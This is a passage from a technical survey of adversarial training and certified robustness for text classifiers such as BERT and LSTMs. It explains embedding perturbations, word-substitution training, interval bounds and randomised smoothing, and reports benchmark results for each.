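2. Run the model on X + δ, compute the loss for the label "positive", and work back through the layers to find the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ.
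3. Move the perturbation uphill by a step of length α, so that δ becomes δ + α·g/‖g‖.
4. If δ is now longer than the budget ε, shrink it to length ε. For example, if ε is 0.5, two steps of 0.3 in the same direction would take δ to about 0.6, and the projection would cut it back to 0.5.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as the computing budget allows, usually one to three times in all.
6. Add the loss on the original X to the loss on X + δ, treating δ as a constant.
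7. Change the model's parameters slightly to lower this sum, then compute new perturbations for the next batch.

The budget applies to the whole text, so most of the movement goes to the words that affect the loss most. Miyato and colleagues used a shorter version with no random start and a single step to the edge of the ball, δ = ε·g/‖g‖.

### The true label or the model's own prediction

The steps above look for the perturbation that most increases the loss on the true label. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) describe in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, looks instead for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction. The added loss is

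KL[ p(· | X) ‖ p(· | X + δ) ]

where p(· | X) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for X. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same.

Suppose the model gives the example review a probability of 0.85 for positive, and the worst perturbation lowers this to 0.60. The label-based loss is then −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and the virtual loss is 0.15. Now suppose the model wrongly gives the review a probability of only 0.30 for positive, and gives the same probability everywhere in the ball. The label-based loss is 1.20, but the virtual loss is zero because the prediction never changes. The virtual loss also penalises a rise in confidence, though less. A change from 0.85 to 0.95 gives a loss of 0.07.

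Virtual training smooths the model's output around each text in the direction where it changes fastest, while the ordinary loss trains the model to give the correct answer. TRADES later used the same kind of penalty for images. Virtual training needs the random start because at the text itself the divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues needed at most two extra pairs of forward and backward passes through the network to approximate the loss and its gradient.

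Because the penalty doesn't involve the label, a developer can also apply it to unlabelled texts. IMDB has 25,000 labelled training reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. Miyato and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, first to predict the next word and then to classify. These were the error rates on unaltered test texts, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
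|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review snippets) | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | – |

The label-based method lowered the error on all five datasets. The virtual method lowered it further on four, but on the fifth, Rotten Tomatoes, virtual training alone did worse than ordinary training. That dataset has fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets, averaging 20 words each, and the team added nearly 8 million unlabelled product reviews. They suspect that the penalty on the unlabelled texts overwhelmed the ordinary loss, so the model learned to favour stable answers over correct ones.

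Random noise accounts for only part of the improvement. On IMDB, adding random perturbations to the labelled reviews lowered the error to 7.20%, which is a sixth of the reduction achieved with adversarial perturbations. Adding noise to the unlabelled reviews as well lowered the error to 6.78%, about 40% of the reduction achieved with virtual adversarial training.

Training also rearranged the embeddings. "Bad" fell from third-nearest neighbour of "good" to 19th with adversarial training and 21st with virtual training, but stayed in the top ten with random noise. The neighbours of "great" moved closer, with the cosine distance to the nearest falling from 0.244 to 0.159. Opposites moved apart and words of similar sentiment moved together, which would make it easier for a ball to include synonyms without opposites. But a cosine distance of 0.159 is still a straight-line distance of about 9 for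 embeddings of typical length, well outside a ball of radius 5.

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) handles the gap between embeddings and words differently, by allowing movement only in directions that point towards actual words. But most later work still allowed movement in any direction within a ball. As recently as August 2026, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* trained a detector in two ways, using perturbations within a ball around a text's feature vector and rewrites from a language model.

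### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

By 2019 most text classifiers were made by fine-tuning a pretrained model such as BERT, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Three methods adapted embedding perturbations to these larger models. Their developers tested them mainly on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, most of them classification. The largest task, MNLI, has 393,000 training pairs of sentences. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

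Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, made better use of each PGD step. Every step already runs the network forwards and backwards to find the gradient for the perturbation, and the same backward pass can produce the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. Ordinary PGD training discards these parameter gradients until the last step. FreeLB averages them over all K steps and then updates the model once:

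min over θ of E [ (1/K) · Σₜ L(f(X + δₜ), y) ],  t = 0, …, K − 1

The model therefore trains on K differently perturbed copies of each text, from the random starting point outwards, as if the batch were K times larger. FreeAT, an earlier method for images, updated the model after every step, so it trained on perturbations computed for a slightly older version of the model.

Dropout causes a similar mismatch, because it switches off different parts of the network at each step. Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts switched off throughout the K steps. On RTE, a task similar to MNLI but with only 2,500 training examples, median accuracy over five runs was 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB and changing dropout, and 88.1% with FreeLB and fixed dropout. FreeLB raised the average GLUE test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models,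 which are larger than BERT-base and pretrained on about ten times as much text, from 88.5 to 88.8.

SMART applies the virtual penalty to fine-tuning and adds a second restraint. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, minimise a sum of three terms:

loss on the labels + λ · (largest change in prediction within the ball) + μ · (change in prediction from earlier versions of the model)

The last term, a Bregman proximal penalty, compares the model's predictions with those of a running average of its earlier versions. It keeps each update small, so fine-tuning doesn't wipe out what the model learned in pretraining. With SMART, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE.

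SMART limits the perturbation to a tiny 0.00001 per coordinate. BERT-base embeddings have 768 coordinates per token, so the whole perturbation of a 30-token text has a length of at most 0.00001 × √(30 × 768), or about 0.0015. The single gradient step can move a coordinate by up to 0.001, a hundred times the limit, and the projection then cuts it back. Most coordinates end up at the limit, much as after an FGSM step.

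ALUM (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*) moves the perturbation into pretraining, when BERT learns to fill in missing words. Several words often fit a gap equally well, so the "correct" answer is an unreliable label. Liu, Cheng and colleagues therefore used the virtual penalty, which they found worked better than the label-based one, and gave it ten times as much weight in pretraining as in fine-tuning. They trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps, then with the penalty for another 500,000, using a single gradient step each time and leaving out SMART's proximal term.

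The perturbations made each training step slower, so the team also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as training ALUM. On MNLI, BERT scored 84.5% after the usual million steps and 85.0% with the extra steps, while ALUM scored 85.8%. On version 2.0 of SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, the scores were 76.5, 77.8 and 80.2. The extra training time accounts for less than half of ALUM's gain on either test.

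All three methods have results on MNLI, each with its own baseline:

| Method | BERT-base: ordinary | BERT-base: with method | RoBERTa-large: ordinary | RoBERTa-large: with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 84.6 | 85.7 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| SMART | 84.5 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| ALUM | 85.0 | 85.8 | 90.2 | 90.9 |

FreeLB's BERT figures come from the official test set, and the rest come from the development set, which researchers also use to choose settings. In ALUM's row, the ordinary figure for BERT is the one with extra steps.

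### Why text models gained accuracy

These gains surprised researchers who knew the results for images. According to Zhu and colleagues, adversarial training had lowered image classifiers' clean accuracy by as much as 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Text models became more accurate on ordinary inputs under what looked like the same training. Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one could be true.

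One possible explanation is regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Fine-tuning adjusts the 110 million parameters of BERT-base, or the 356 million of RoBERTa-large, using as few as 2,500 examples. A model that has to give the same answer throughout a ball around each example has fewer ways to memorise the examples. Consistent with this, SMART gained 7.7 points on RTE but only 1.1 on MNLI, which has over 150 times as much training data. Tsipras and colleagues had likewise found that adversarial training improved the clean accuracy of image classifiers when training images were scarce.

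In *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, Pan, Hang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on clean and perturbed examples. They added a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of a text and its perturbed copy together and pushes those of other texts away. On three datasets of requests to chatbots, this model averaged 94.5% with half the training data, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary model trained on all of it. On seven GLUE tasks, the perturbations alone raised the average from 88.1 to 88.9, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 89.4.

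If the benefit comes from regularisation in general, other regularisers should work about as well, and on RTE one did. Ordinary BERT reached 63.5% accuracy there, and the full SMART method reached 71.2%. When Jiang and colleagues removed SMART's adversarial penalty and kept only the proximal one, accuracy was 70.8%. Keeping only the adversarial penalty gave 71.2%. Since either penalty alone produced all or nearly all of the gain, the RTE result is poor evidence for adversarial perturbations in particular. The perturbations mattered more on MNLI, where removing them lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%, close to ordinary BERT's 84.5%.

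Results on small tasks are also noisy. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary RoBERTa-large scores on RTE had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over five runs, and FreeLB's gain was 2.5 points. The gains from Pan and colleagues' method for RoBERTa-large were not statistically significant on the three smallest GLUE tasks they used, including RTE. The tasks that seem to support regularisation most strongly therefore have the least reliable results.

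A more specific explanation is that adversarial training makes the model's output smoother around each text, and that smoother models do better on new texts. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a decision boundary bending away from the training points. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the loss could rise near each text. They used 2,000 PGD steps to find the highest loss within a ball around the text, then subtracted the loss at the text itself. They chose each ball so that PGD found no point in it where a reference model, here the one trained with FreeLB, misclassified the text. The first three columns of figures show the median rise in loss, in units of 0.0001, for texts that all the models classified correctly. The other three show the models' scores on ordinary development texts.

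| Task | Rise: ordinary | Rise: PGD | Rise: FreeLB | Score: ordinary | Score: PGD | Score: FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 6.1 | 128.2 | 1.4 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 102 | 57 | 36 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

FreeLB had the smallest rise on every task, which is direct evidence that it flattened the loss around these texts. Using the PGD-trained model as the reference gave similar results. To check the search, Zhu and colleagues started PGD from 100 random points, and it reached almost the same value each time.

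The link from smoothness to accuracy is weaker. On CoLA, the loss rose about 20 times as much in the PGD-trained model as in the ordinary one, but the score still improved. On MRPC, both methods made the model smoother and slightly lowered its score. The measurement is also a poor guide to the distance to the decision boundary, because the rises are so small that they would hardly change the predicted probabilities, and the balls were chosen to keep the reference model correct.

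The size of the budget may explain why so little clean accuracy was lost. Image researchers set the budget according to the attacks they want to resist, and accept the resulting loss of clean accuracy. Text researchers usually chose the budget that gave the best clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues tuned ε on held-out reviews, and Pan and colleagues tried four values between 0.0001 and 0.02. As ε approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary training, so developers who can choose a small ε should rarely lose much accuracy. The chosen budgets were also small compared with the distance between words, so there was little risk of training the model to ignore a real change of meaning.

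One could test this directly by widening the ball until it includes a word's synonyms and checking whether clean accuracy falls. Li, Xu and colleagues partly did this in 2021, when they removed FreeLB's limit on the size of the perturbation and found that the method then defended better against word substitution.

Liu and colleagues suggest two further reasons but did not test them. ALUM's pretraining uses huge amounts of unlabelled text, whereas most of the work that found a conflict between robustness and accuracy used only labelled data. Small movements in embedding space may also stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do, so less of the training is spent on inputs the model will never receive. Better embeddings could also contribute. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that adversarial training made a language model's embeddings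 more diverse and improved its predictions, and the changed neighbours of "good" and "great" are consistent with that explanation.

### How far a perturbation reaches into the model

BERT's encoder layers turn each token's embedding into a contextualised representation, a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. A small classifier then uses the encoder's output to choose a label. A perturbation could raise the loss by changing the encoder's output substantially, or by changing it slightly in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive. In the second case, training might correct the classifier and leave the encoder mostly unchanged.

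Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, compared the two effects while fine-tuning BERT on four tasks. They recorded how high a perturbation pushed the loss, and the cosine similarity between each token's representations before and after the perturbation. For each text, they used the similarity of the token that changed most. They averaged both measures over the first fifth of training, before the model had become robust.

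PGD perturbations raised the loss more than random ones on all four tasks. On MNLI and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), they also changed the representations substantially, and training on them raised accuracy by 0.9 and 1.2 points respectively. The other two tasks are multiple-choice. On DREAM, which has questions about dialogues, PGD changed the representations only slightly more than random noise did. On HellaSWAG, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, PGD changed the representations no more than noise did, and training on the perturbations lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%.

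Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps only if the perturbations disturb the encoder. Their method, CreAT, therefore looks for a perturbation that does both:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(f(X + δ), y) − τ · S(h(X), h(X + δ)) ]

Here h is the encoder's output, S is the cosine similarity and τ sets the weight of the change in representation. With τ = 0 this is ordinary PGD training. The extra term had its effect mostly in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. In the lower layers, the two kinds of perturbation changed the representations by similar amounts.

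On five tasks, including DREAM and HellaSWAG, BERT-base averaged 56.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, 55.5 with PGD, 56.4 with FreeLB, 56.2 with SMART and 58.3 with CreAT. On MNLI, all the adversarial methods scored within half a point of one another. The gains from FreeLB and SMART on GLUE evidently don't extend to every kind of task, at least for this model.

Other results complicate the explanation. When Wu and colleagues dropped the label loss and looked only for the largest change in representation, accuracy on MNLI fell to 83.5%, below the 84.3% of ordinary fine-tuning, so disturbing the encoder is not enough by itself. FreeLB also scored either 36.6% or 39.8% on HellaSWAG, depending on the step size. Zhu and colleagues had found that FreeLB improved RoBERTa-large from 77.6% to 78.8% on another test of common-sense reasoning, so the method can help on tasks of this type. The comparison covers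 only four tasks, which also differ in format and difficulty, so the evidence linking disturbed representations to better accuracy is suggestive at most.

Wu and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial GLUE, which contains actual altered sentences, some with changed words or structure and some written by people. BERT-base averaged 35.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.6% with FreeLB. On the film-review sentences, FreeLB made no real difference, scoring 31.6% against 32.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Continued pretraining with CreAT raised the average to 39.1%, compared with 36.4% for the same amount of ordinary pretraining. All of these models got most of the altered sentences wrong. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern for sentiment classifiers. Embedding perturbations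 gave the best clean accuracy but weak protection against word-substitution attacks.

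## From 2018: training on rewritten sentences and on whole sets of synonyms

Training on sentences with changed words is a more direct defence than perturbing embeddings. In adversarial data augmentation, the developer attacks a trained classifier, adds the successful rewrites to the training set under their original labels, and trains again. But those rewrites exploit the old classifier's weaknesses, and the new one may have others. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) points out that most earlier studies tested the retrained model only against the attack that had generated its training examples.

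### HotFlip

To keep the rewrites up to date, the developer has to generate new ones as the model changes, which calls for a fast attack. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, built one for classifiers that read text one character at a time. The classifier receives each character as a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, where the entry for the actual character is 1 and the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by approximately

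∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

One backward pass through the network gives every derivative in this formula, and therefore an estimate for every possible flip. Trying the flips individually would be much slower, because a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 of them. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

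Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier on AG News, a collection of news items on four topics. For each training text, they computed the gradient once and flipped the highest-scoring 20% of characters at once. Their test attack was stronger because it recomputed the gradient after each flip and kept the ten most promising versions as it went. The table gives results on the full test set, in per cent.

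| Training | Error on clean texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27 | 98.16 |
| Character changes chosen without gradients | 8.60 | 95.63 |
| Perturbed embeddings (Miyato and colleagues' method) | 8.03 | 87.43 |
| HotFlip | 7.65 | 69.32 |

Training on real character changes gave more protection than training on perturbed embeddings, and it also lowered the error on clean texts. The test attack still fooled the best model on more than two thirds of the texts, at least partly because the attack used in training was weaker.

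HotFlip can also swap whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one or two swaps per sentence, and required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the word it replaced. Under these limits, HotFlip changed the classifier's label for only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

### A2T: attacking the model between passes

Word-substitution attacks such as TextFooler succeed far more often, but they are slow, and they use extra neural networks that compete with the classifier for memory. Yoo and Qi designed a cheaper attack, A2T ("attacking to training"), and ran it between passes through the training data instead of before every update. Their procedure for BERT and RoBERTa has six steps:

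1. Train the model for one pass on the original texts.
2. Shuffle the texts and start attacking the current model, one text at a time.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, and rank the words by the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
4. Going down the ranking, try up to 20 substitutes for each word from the same kind of synonym space that TextFooler uses. Filter them as TextFooler does, but with a smaller model to compare sentence meanings. Change at most 10% of the words and query the classifier at most 200 times.
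5. If the label changes, keep the rewrite under its original label. If the attack fails, skip the text. Stop when the rewrites amount to 20% of the training set.
6. Train for one pass on the originals and the rewrites, giving their losses equal weight, and return to step 2. Do this three times.

Step 3 accounts for most of the time saved. TextFooler's deletion test runs the classifier 239 times for an average IMDB review, whereas A2T uses one forward and one backward pass. Overall, A2T's attack takes about a third as long as TextFooler's.

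The next table shows how often attacks succeeded against BERT before and after A2T training. The PWWS attack takes its synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. The PSO attack searches many combinations of words at once, using substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences like those in MNLI. All figures are percentages from Yoo and Qi.

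| | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T attack | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |
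| Clean accuracy | 94.0 → 94.5 | 85.4 → 85.6 | 96.3 → 96.7 | 90.3 → 90.2 |

A2T barely lowered clean accuracy and protected well against its own attack. This protection carried over to the other attacks on IMDB but mostly not on the other datasets, and TextFooler succeeded slightly more often on Yelp than before. Some of the benefit on IMDB came from having more training texts. When Yoo and Qi instead added a similar number of non-adversarial texts, translated into German and back, the A2T attack's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. Another ordinary augmentation method lowered it to 29.5%.

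The choice of substitutes affected clean accuracy. A variant that took its substitutes from BERT's suggestions lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets, including from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that some of BERT's suggestions changed the meaning of the text, so the original label was no longer right.

Yoo and Qi also collected TextFooler rewrites of IMDB reviews that had fooled ordinary BERT, and the A2T-trained model labelled 94% of them correctly. But new TextFooler attacks on the A2T-trained model succeeded on 66% of the reviews tried. The model had learned to handle the old rewrites, but most reviews had other rewrites nearby that still fooled it. They also found that training brought BERT's representations of a text and its old rewrites closer together, but that measurement doesn't cover rewrites that no one had yet found.

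### How much of the permitted set a few rewrites cover

A2T makes three adversarial passes and rewrites 20% of the training texts in each, which averages 0.6 rewrites per text. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ permitted versions, so training on so few can protect the model against the rest only if it generalises from one rewrite to another.

Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short runs of words, with four random rewrites of every IMDB training review. Its accuracy under a genetic-algorithm attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. They tried up to 64 rewrites per review, but none of these models became highly robust. Many of the remaining errors appeared only after the attack had changed a large number of words, and random rewrites cover very few of the possible combinations of so many changes.

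Adversarial rewrites should teach a classifier more than these random ones. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the coverage of HotFlip training exactly by using sets small enough to check in full. They took short sentences from film reviews and allowed up to three changes, either synonym swaps or typos that hit a neighbouring key. The largest set for one sentence had 1,436,026 versions with typos and 5,136 with synonyms. In the table, "exhaustive" is the percentage of sentences for which the classifier labelled every permitted version correctly.

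| Training | Typos: clean | Typos: HotFlip attack | Typos: exhaustive | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: HotFlip attack | Synonyms: exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Random rewrites | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| HotFlip rewrites | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

Measured by the attack, HotFlip training had doubled the model's robustness to typos. But the exhaustive check found typos the attack had missed, and these fooled the model on two thirds of the sentences that had seemed safe. In one of them, "you've seen them a million times", mistyping "seen" as "sern" was enough. With synonyms, where the sets were hundreds of times smaller, the attack and the exhaustive check differed by only about two points. So a handful of rewrites can be enough when the permitted set is small, but the sets for long reviews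 are far larger than any in this experiment.

### Training over the convex hull of a word's synonyms

The simplest way to protect the whole set would be to give all synonyms the same embedding, so that no swap could affect the classifier. Jia and colleagues tried grouping words this way and found that chains of near-synonyms link words with very different meanings. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

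Another approach keeps the embeddings separate and trains the classifier on the whole region between them. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains all the points and every straight line between any two of its members. Every point in it is a weighted average of the original points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose that "film" has the embedding (0, 0), "movie" (4, 0) and "flick" (0, 2). Their hull is a triangle:

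```
2  flick
   |    .
1  |    x    .
   |              .
0  film-+----+----+----movie
   0    1    2    3    4
```

The point x, at (1, 1), is 25% "film", 25% "movie" and 50% "flick". The triangle has an area of 4. The smallest upright box around the same three words has an area of 8, and the smallest circle centred on "film" that reaches both synonyms has a radius of 4 and an area of about 50. The differences grow with the number of dimensions. The hull of nine 300-dimensional embeddings has at most eight dimensions, while a box around them can extend in all 300.

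*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists two methods that train over this hull. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), from 2020, is named after the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each list defines one point in the hull. Adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC; Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*) uses the gradient to search for the most damaging weights.

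ASCC replaces the embedding of word i with a mixture of its permitted substitutes:

v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · v(sᵢⱼ),  with wᵢⱼ = exp(ŵᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ŵᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the jth permitted word at position i, including the original. The numbers ŵ can take any value, because the formula always turns them into valid weights. The search can therefore follow the gradient freely and never has to project a point back into the hull. For each text, it looks for the weights that maximise

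β · KL[ p(· | X) ‖ p(· | X̂) ] − α · (average entropy of the weights)

where X̂ is the text with the mixed embeddings. The left-hand term is the penalty from virtual adversarial training, the change in the model's prediction. Entropy is high when the weights are spread over several words and zero when one word has all the weight. For the point x above it is 1.04. Subtracting it steers the search towards actual words, the only points in the hull an attacker can use. In one of the paper's comparisons, removing the entropy term lowered accuracy under PWWS from 75.7% to 61.6%.

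The shape of the region seems to matter a great deal. Dong and colleagues trained an LSTM on IMDB in several ways and measured its accuracy under attack, in per cent:

| Training region | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ball, with Miyato and colleagues' method | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Box, with Jia and colleagues' method | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Hull, with ASCC | 79.0 | 77.1 |

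However, the methods differ in more than the shape they use. For instance, Jia and colleagues' method computes bounds over the box instead of searching it for a bad point. The gap between box and hull was also smaller with a CNN, at 75.0% for the box and 78.2% for the hull under the genetic attack.

ASCC changes the embeddings as well as the rest of the classifier. When the developer treats a perturbation as a constant, as Miyato and colleagues did, each update adjusts only the embeddings of the words in the text. In ASCC the mixture depends on the embeddings of all the permitted substitutes, so each update adjusts those too. Dong and colleagues initialized an LSTM with the resulting embeddings and trained it in the ordinary way. It reached 73.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.9% for the same kind of model without them. Much of ASCC's protection therefore comes from the embeddings.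 A classifier becomes harder to attack if its boundary moves away from a text, or if the embeddings of the synonyms move closer together while the boundary stays where it is.

### Interval bounds: one layer worked through

ASCC's search may still miss the worst point in the hull. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes ranges instead of searching. Jia and colleagues start with the smallest upright box around a word and its substitutes. For "film", "movie" and "flick", the box runs from 0 to 4 in the first coordinate, x₁, and from 0 to 2 in the second, x₂. Each layer of the network then converts the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs.

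Take a small network with one layer of two units, followed by a score gap s that is positive when the label is right:

a = max(0, 0.5x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
s = 2.5 − 0.5a − 0.25b

A sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at its low end and each input with a negative weight is at its high end. It is highest when these are reversed. The sum inside a therefore runs from 0 to 4, and the sum inside b from −2 to 4. Cutting off negative values leaves both a and b between 0 and 4, so the lowest possible s is 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5.

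A negative lower bound means that IBP can't certify the text. But the actual scores are 2.5 for "film", 0.5 for "movie" and 1.5 for "flick", so the classifier is right for all three words. The bound is too low because the box contains the corner (4, 2), where there is no word, and because the calculation combines a = 4 with b = 4, although no point in the box produces both.

Certified training reduces this pessimism by minimising

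(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (highest loss that the bounds allow)

where κ sets the balance. One way to lower the bound's contribution is to move the synonyms. If "movie" moves to (2, 0), the box shrinks to 2 by 2, a can reach only 3 and b only 2, and the lowest possible s becomes 2.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The text is now certified, though nothing in the classifier beyond the embeddings has changed.

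Jia and colleagues found this freedom essential in practice. They passed fixed, pretrained word vectors through a small trainable layer before drawing the boxes. Without this setup, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the held-out reviews they used to choose settings. They also enlarged the boxes gradually from zero during training, because using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points.

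With certified training, the CNN classified 75.0% of IMDB test reviews correctly under the genetic attack, and IBP proved that for 74.2% it classified every permitted version correctly. The true share of reviews with no misclassified version lies between these figures, because the attack can miss versions that cause errors and the IBP bound can be too loose to certify some robust reviews. For the CNN trained on random rewrites, the figures were 35.2% and 0.3%, a range so wide that its true robustness is almost unknown.

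Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 89% to 81%. The certified CNN reached only 86% even on its own training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. When the genetic attack did succeed against it, the CNN had usually been unsure about the original review, which already lay near the boundary. It had given the right label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN.

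Huang and colleagues adapted the bounds to attackers who can change only a few words. A box would include sentences in which every word has changed, so they start from the sentences with one change and stretch each one away from the original. If x₀ is the vector for the original sentence, p is the vector for a version with one change, and δ is the maximum number of changes, the stretched point is x₀ + δ(p − x₀). The convex hull of x₀ and the stretched points contains every sentence with up to δ changes. With δ = 2, for example, a sentence with two changes lies halfway between two stretched points.

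On the film-review sentences with typos, training for a guarantee raised the exhaustively checked accuracy from 25.8% with HotFlip training to 73.1%, and lowered clean accuracy from 79.0% to 74.2%. With synonyms, where the set of permitted changes was smaller, it raised the checked accuracy by less than 2 points, from 74.6% to 76.5%, and lowered clean accuracy by more than 3 points.

Both teams used small networks. Each layer makes the bounds somewhat looser, and in a deep network this looseness accumulates. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT the intervals became too wide to be useful.

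### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks of any depth, because it uses only their outputs. In *SAFER*, the developer makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each copy with random choices from a list of related words, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. Let g(X, c) be the share of copies of text X that the classifier puts in class c. SAFER includes a proof that for any permitted rewrite of X, this share changes by at most some number q. The correct label y is therefore safe if, for every other class c,

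g(X, y) − q > g(X, c) + q

The developer has to evaluate only copies of the original text, however many permitted rewrites there are.

The number q depends on how much the replacement lists of synonymous words overlap. If each list has ten words, and the lists for "film" and "movie" share nine, a random draw for "film" can match a random draw for "movie" 90% of the time. If the attacker swaps two such words, both draws can match 81% of the time, so q is 0.19. A text with 85% of the votes for positive would then keep at least 66%. After four swaps it would still keep just over 50%. After five, q would be 0.41 and the guarantee would fail, because the positive share could fall below half.

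Longer lists overlap more, which strengthens the guarantee, but they bring in words that have little to do with the original. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that SAFER gained some robustness only by dropping from 96% to 82% clean accuracy. The paper's own method, CISS, adds random noise to the learned representation of a text instead of swapping its words. It certified 76.5% of texts on IMDB and 90.6% on Yelp, about 7 points more than the next-best method on each.

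RanMASK, which Zeng, Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2021, hides random words instead of replacing them. A copy that hides every word the attacker changed is identical to a copy of the original text, so the classifier gives both the same label. Suppose each copy of a seven-word review shows only two words. After one change, 15 of the 21 possible copies hide the changed word, so the vote can shift by at most 6/21, or 29 percentage points, and an 85% vote for positive would stay above 50%. After two changes, only 10 of the 21 copies hide both, which is too few to guarantee a positive majority. The guarantee doesn't depend on which words the attacker puts in, so RanMASK needs no synonym list. But the classifier has to label texts with most of their words missing, and the guarantee covers only a few changes.

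The guarantees therefore apply to different classifiers and different sets of changes:

| Method | What keeps its correct label | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The network's own prediction | Any number of words, each replaced by one of up to eight neighbours in a synonym space, if a language model accepts the neighbour in context |
| Huang and colleagues | The network's own prediction | Up to a fixed number of synonyms from the paraphrase database PPDB, or of typos on neighbouring keys |
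| *SAFER* | The majority vote | Replacements from a synonym list that the developer chose in advance |
| RanMASK | The majority vote | Any replacement of up to a fixed number of words |

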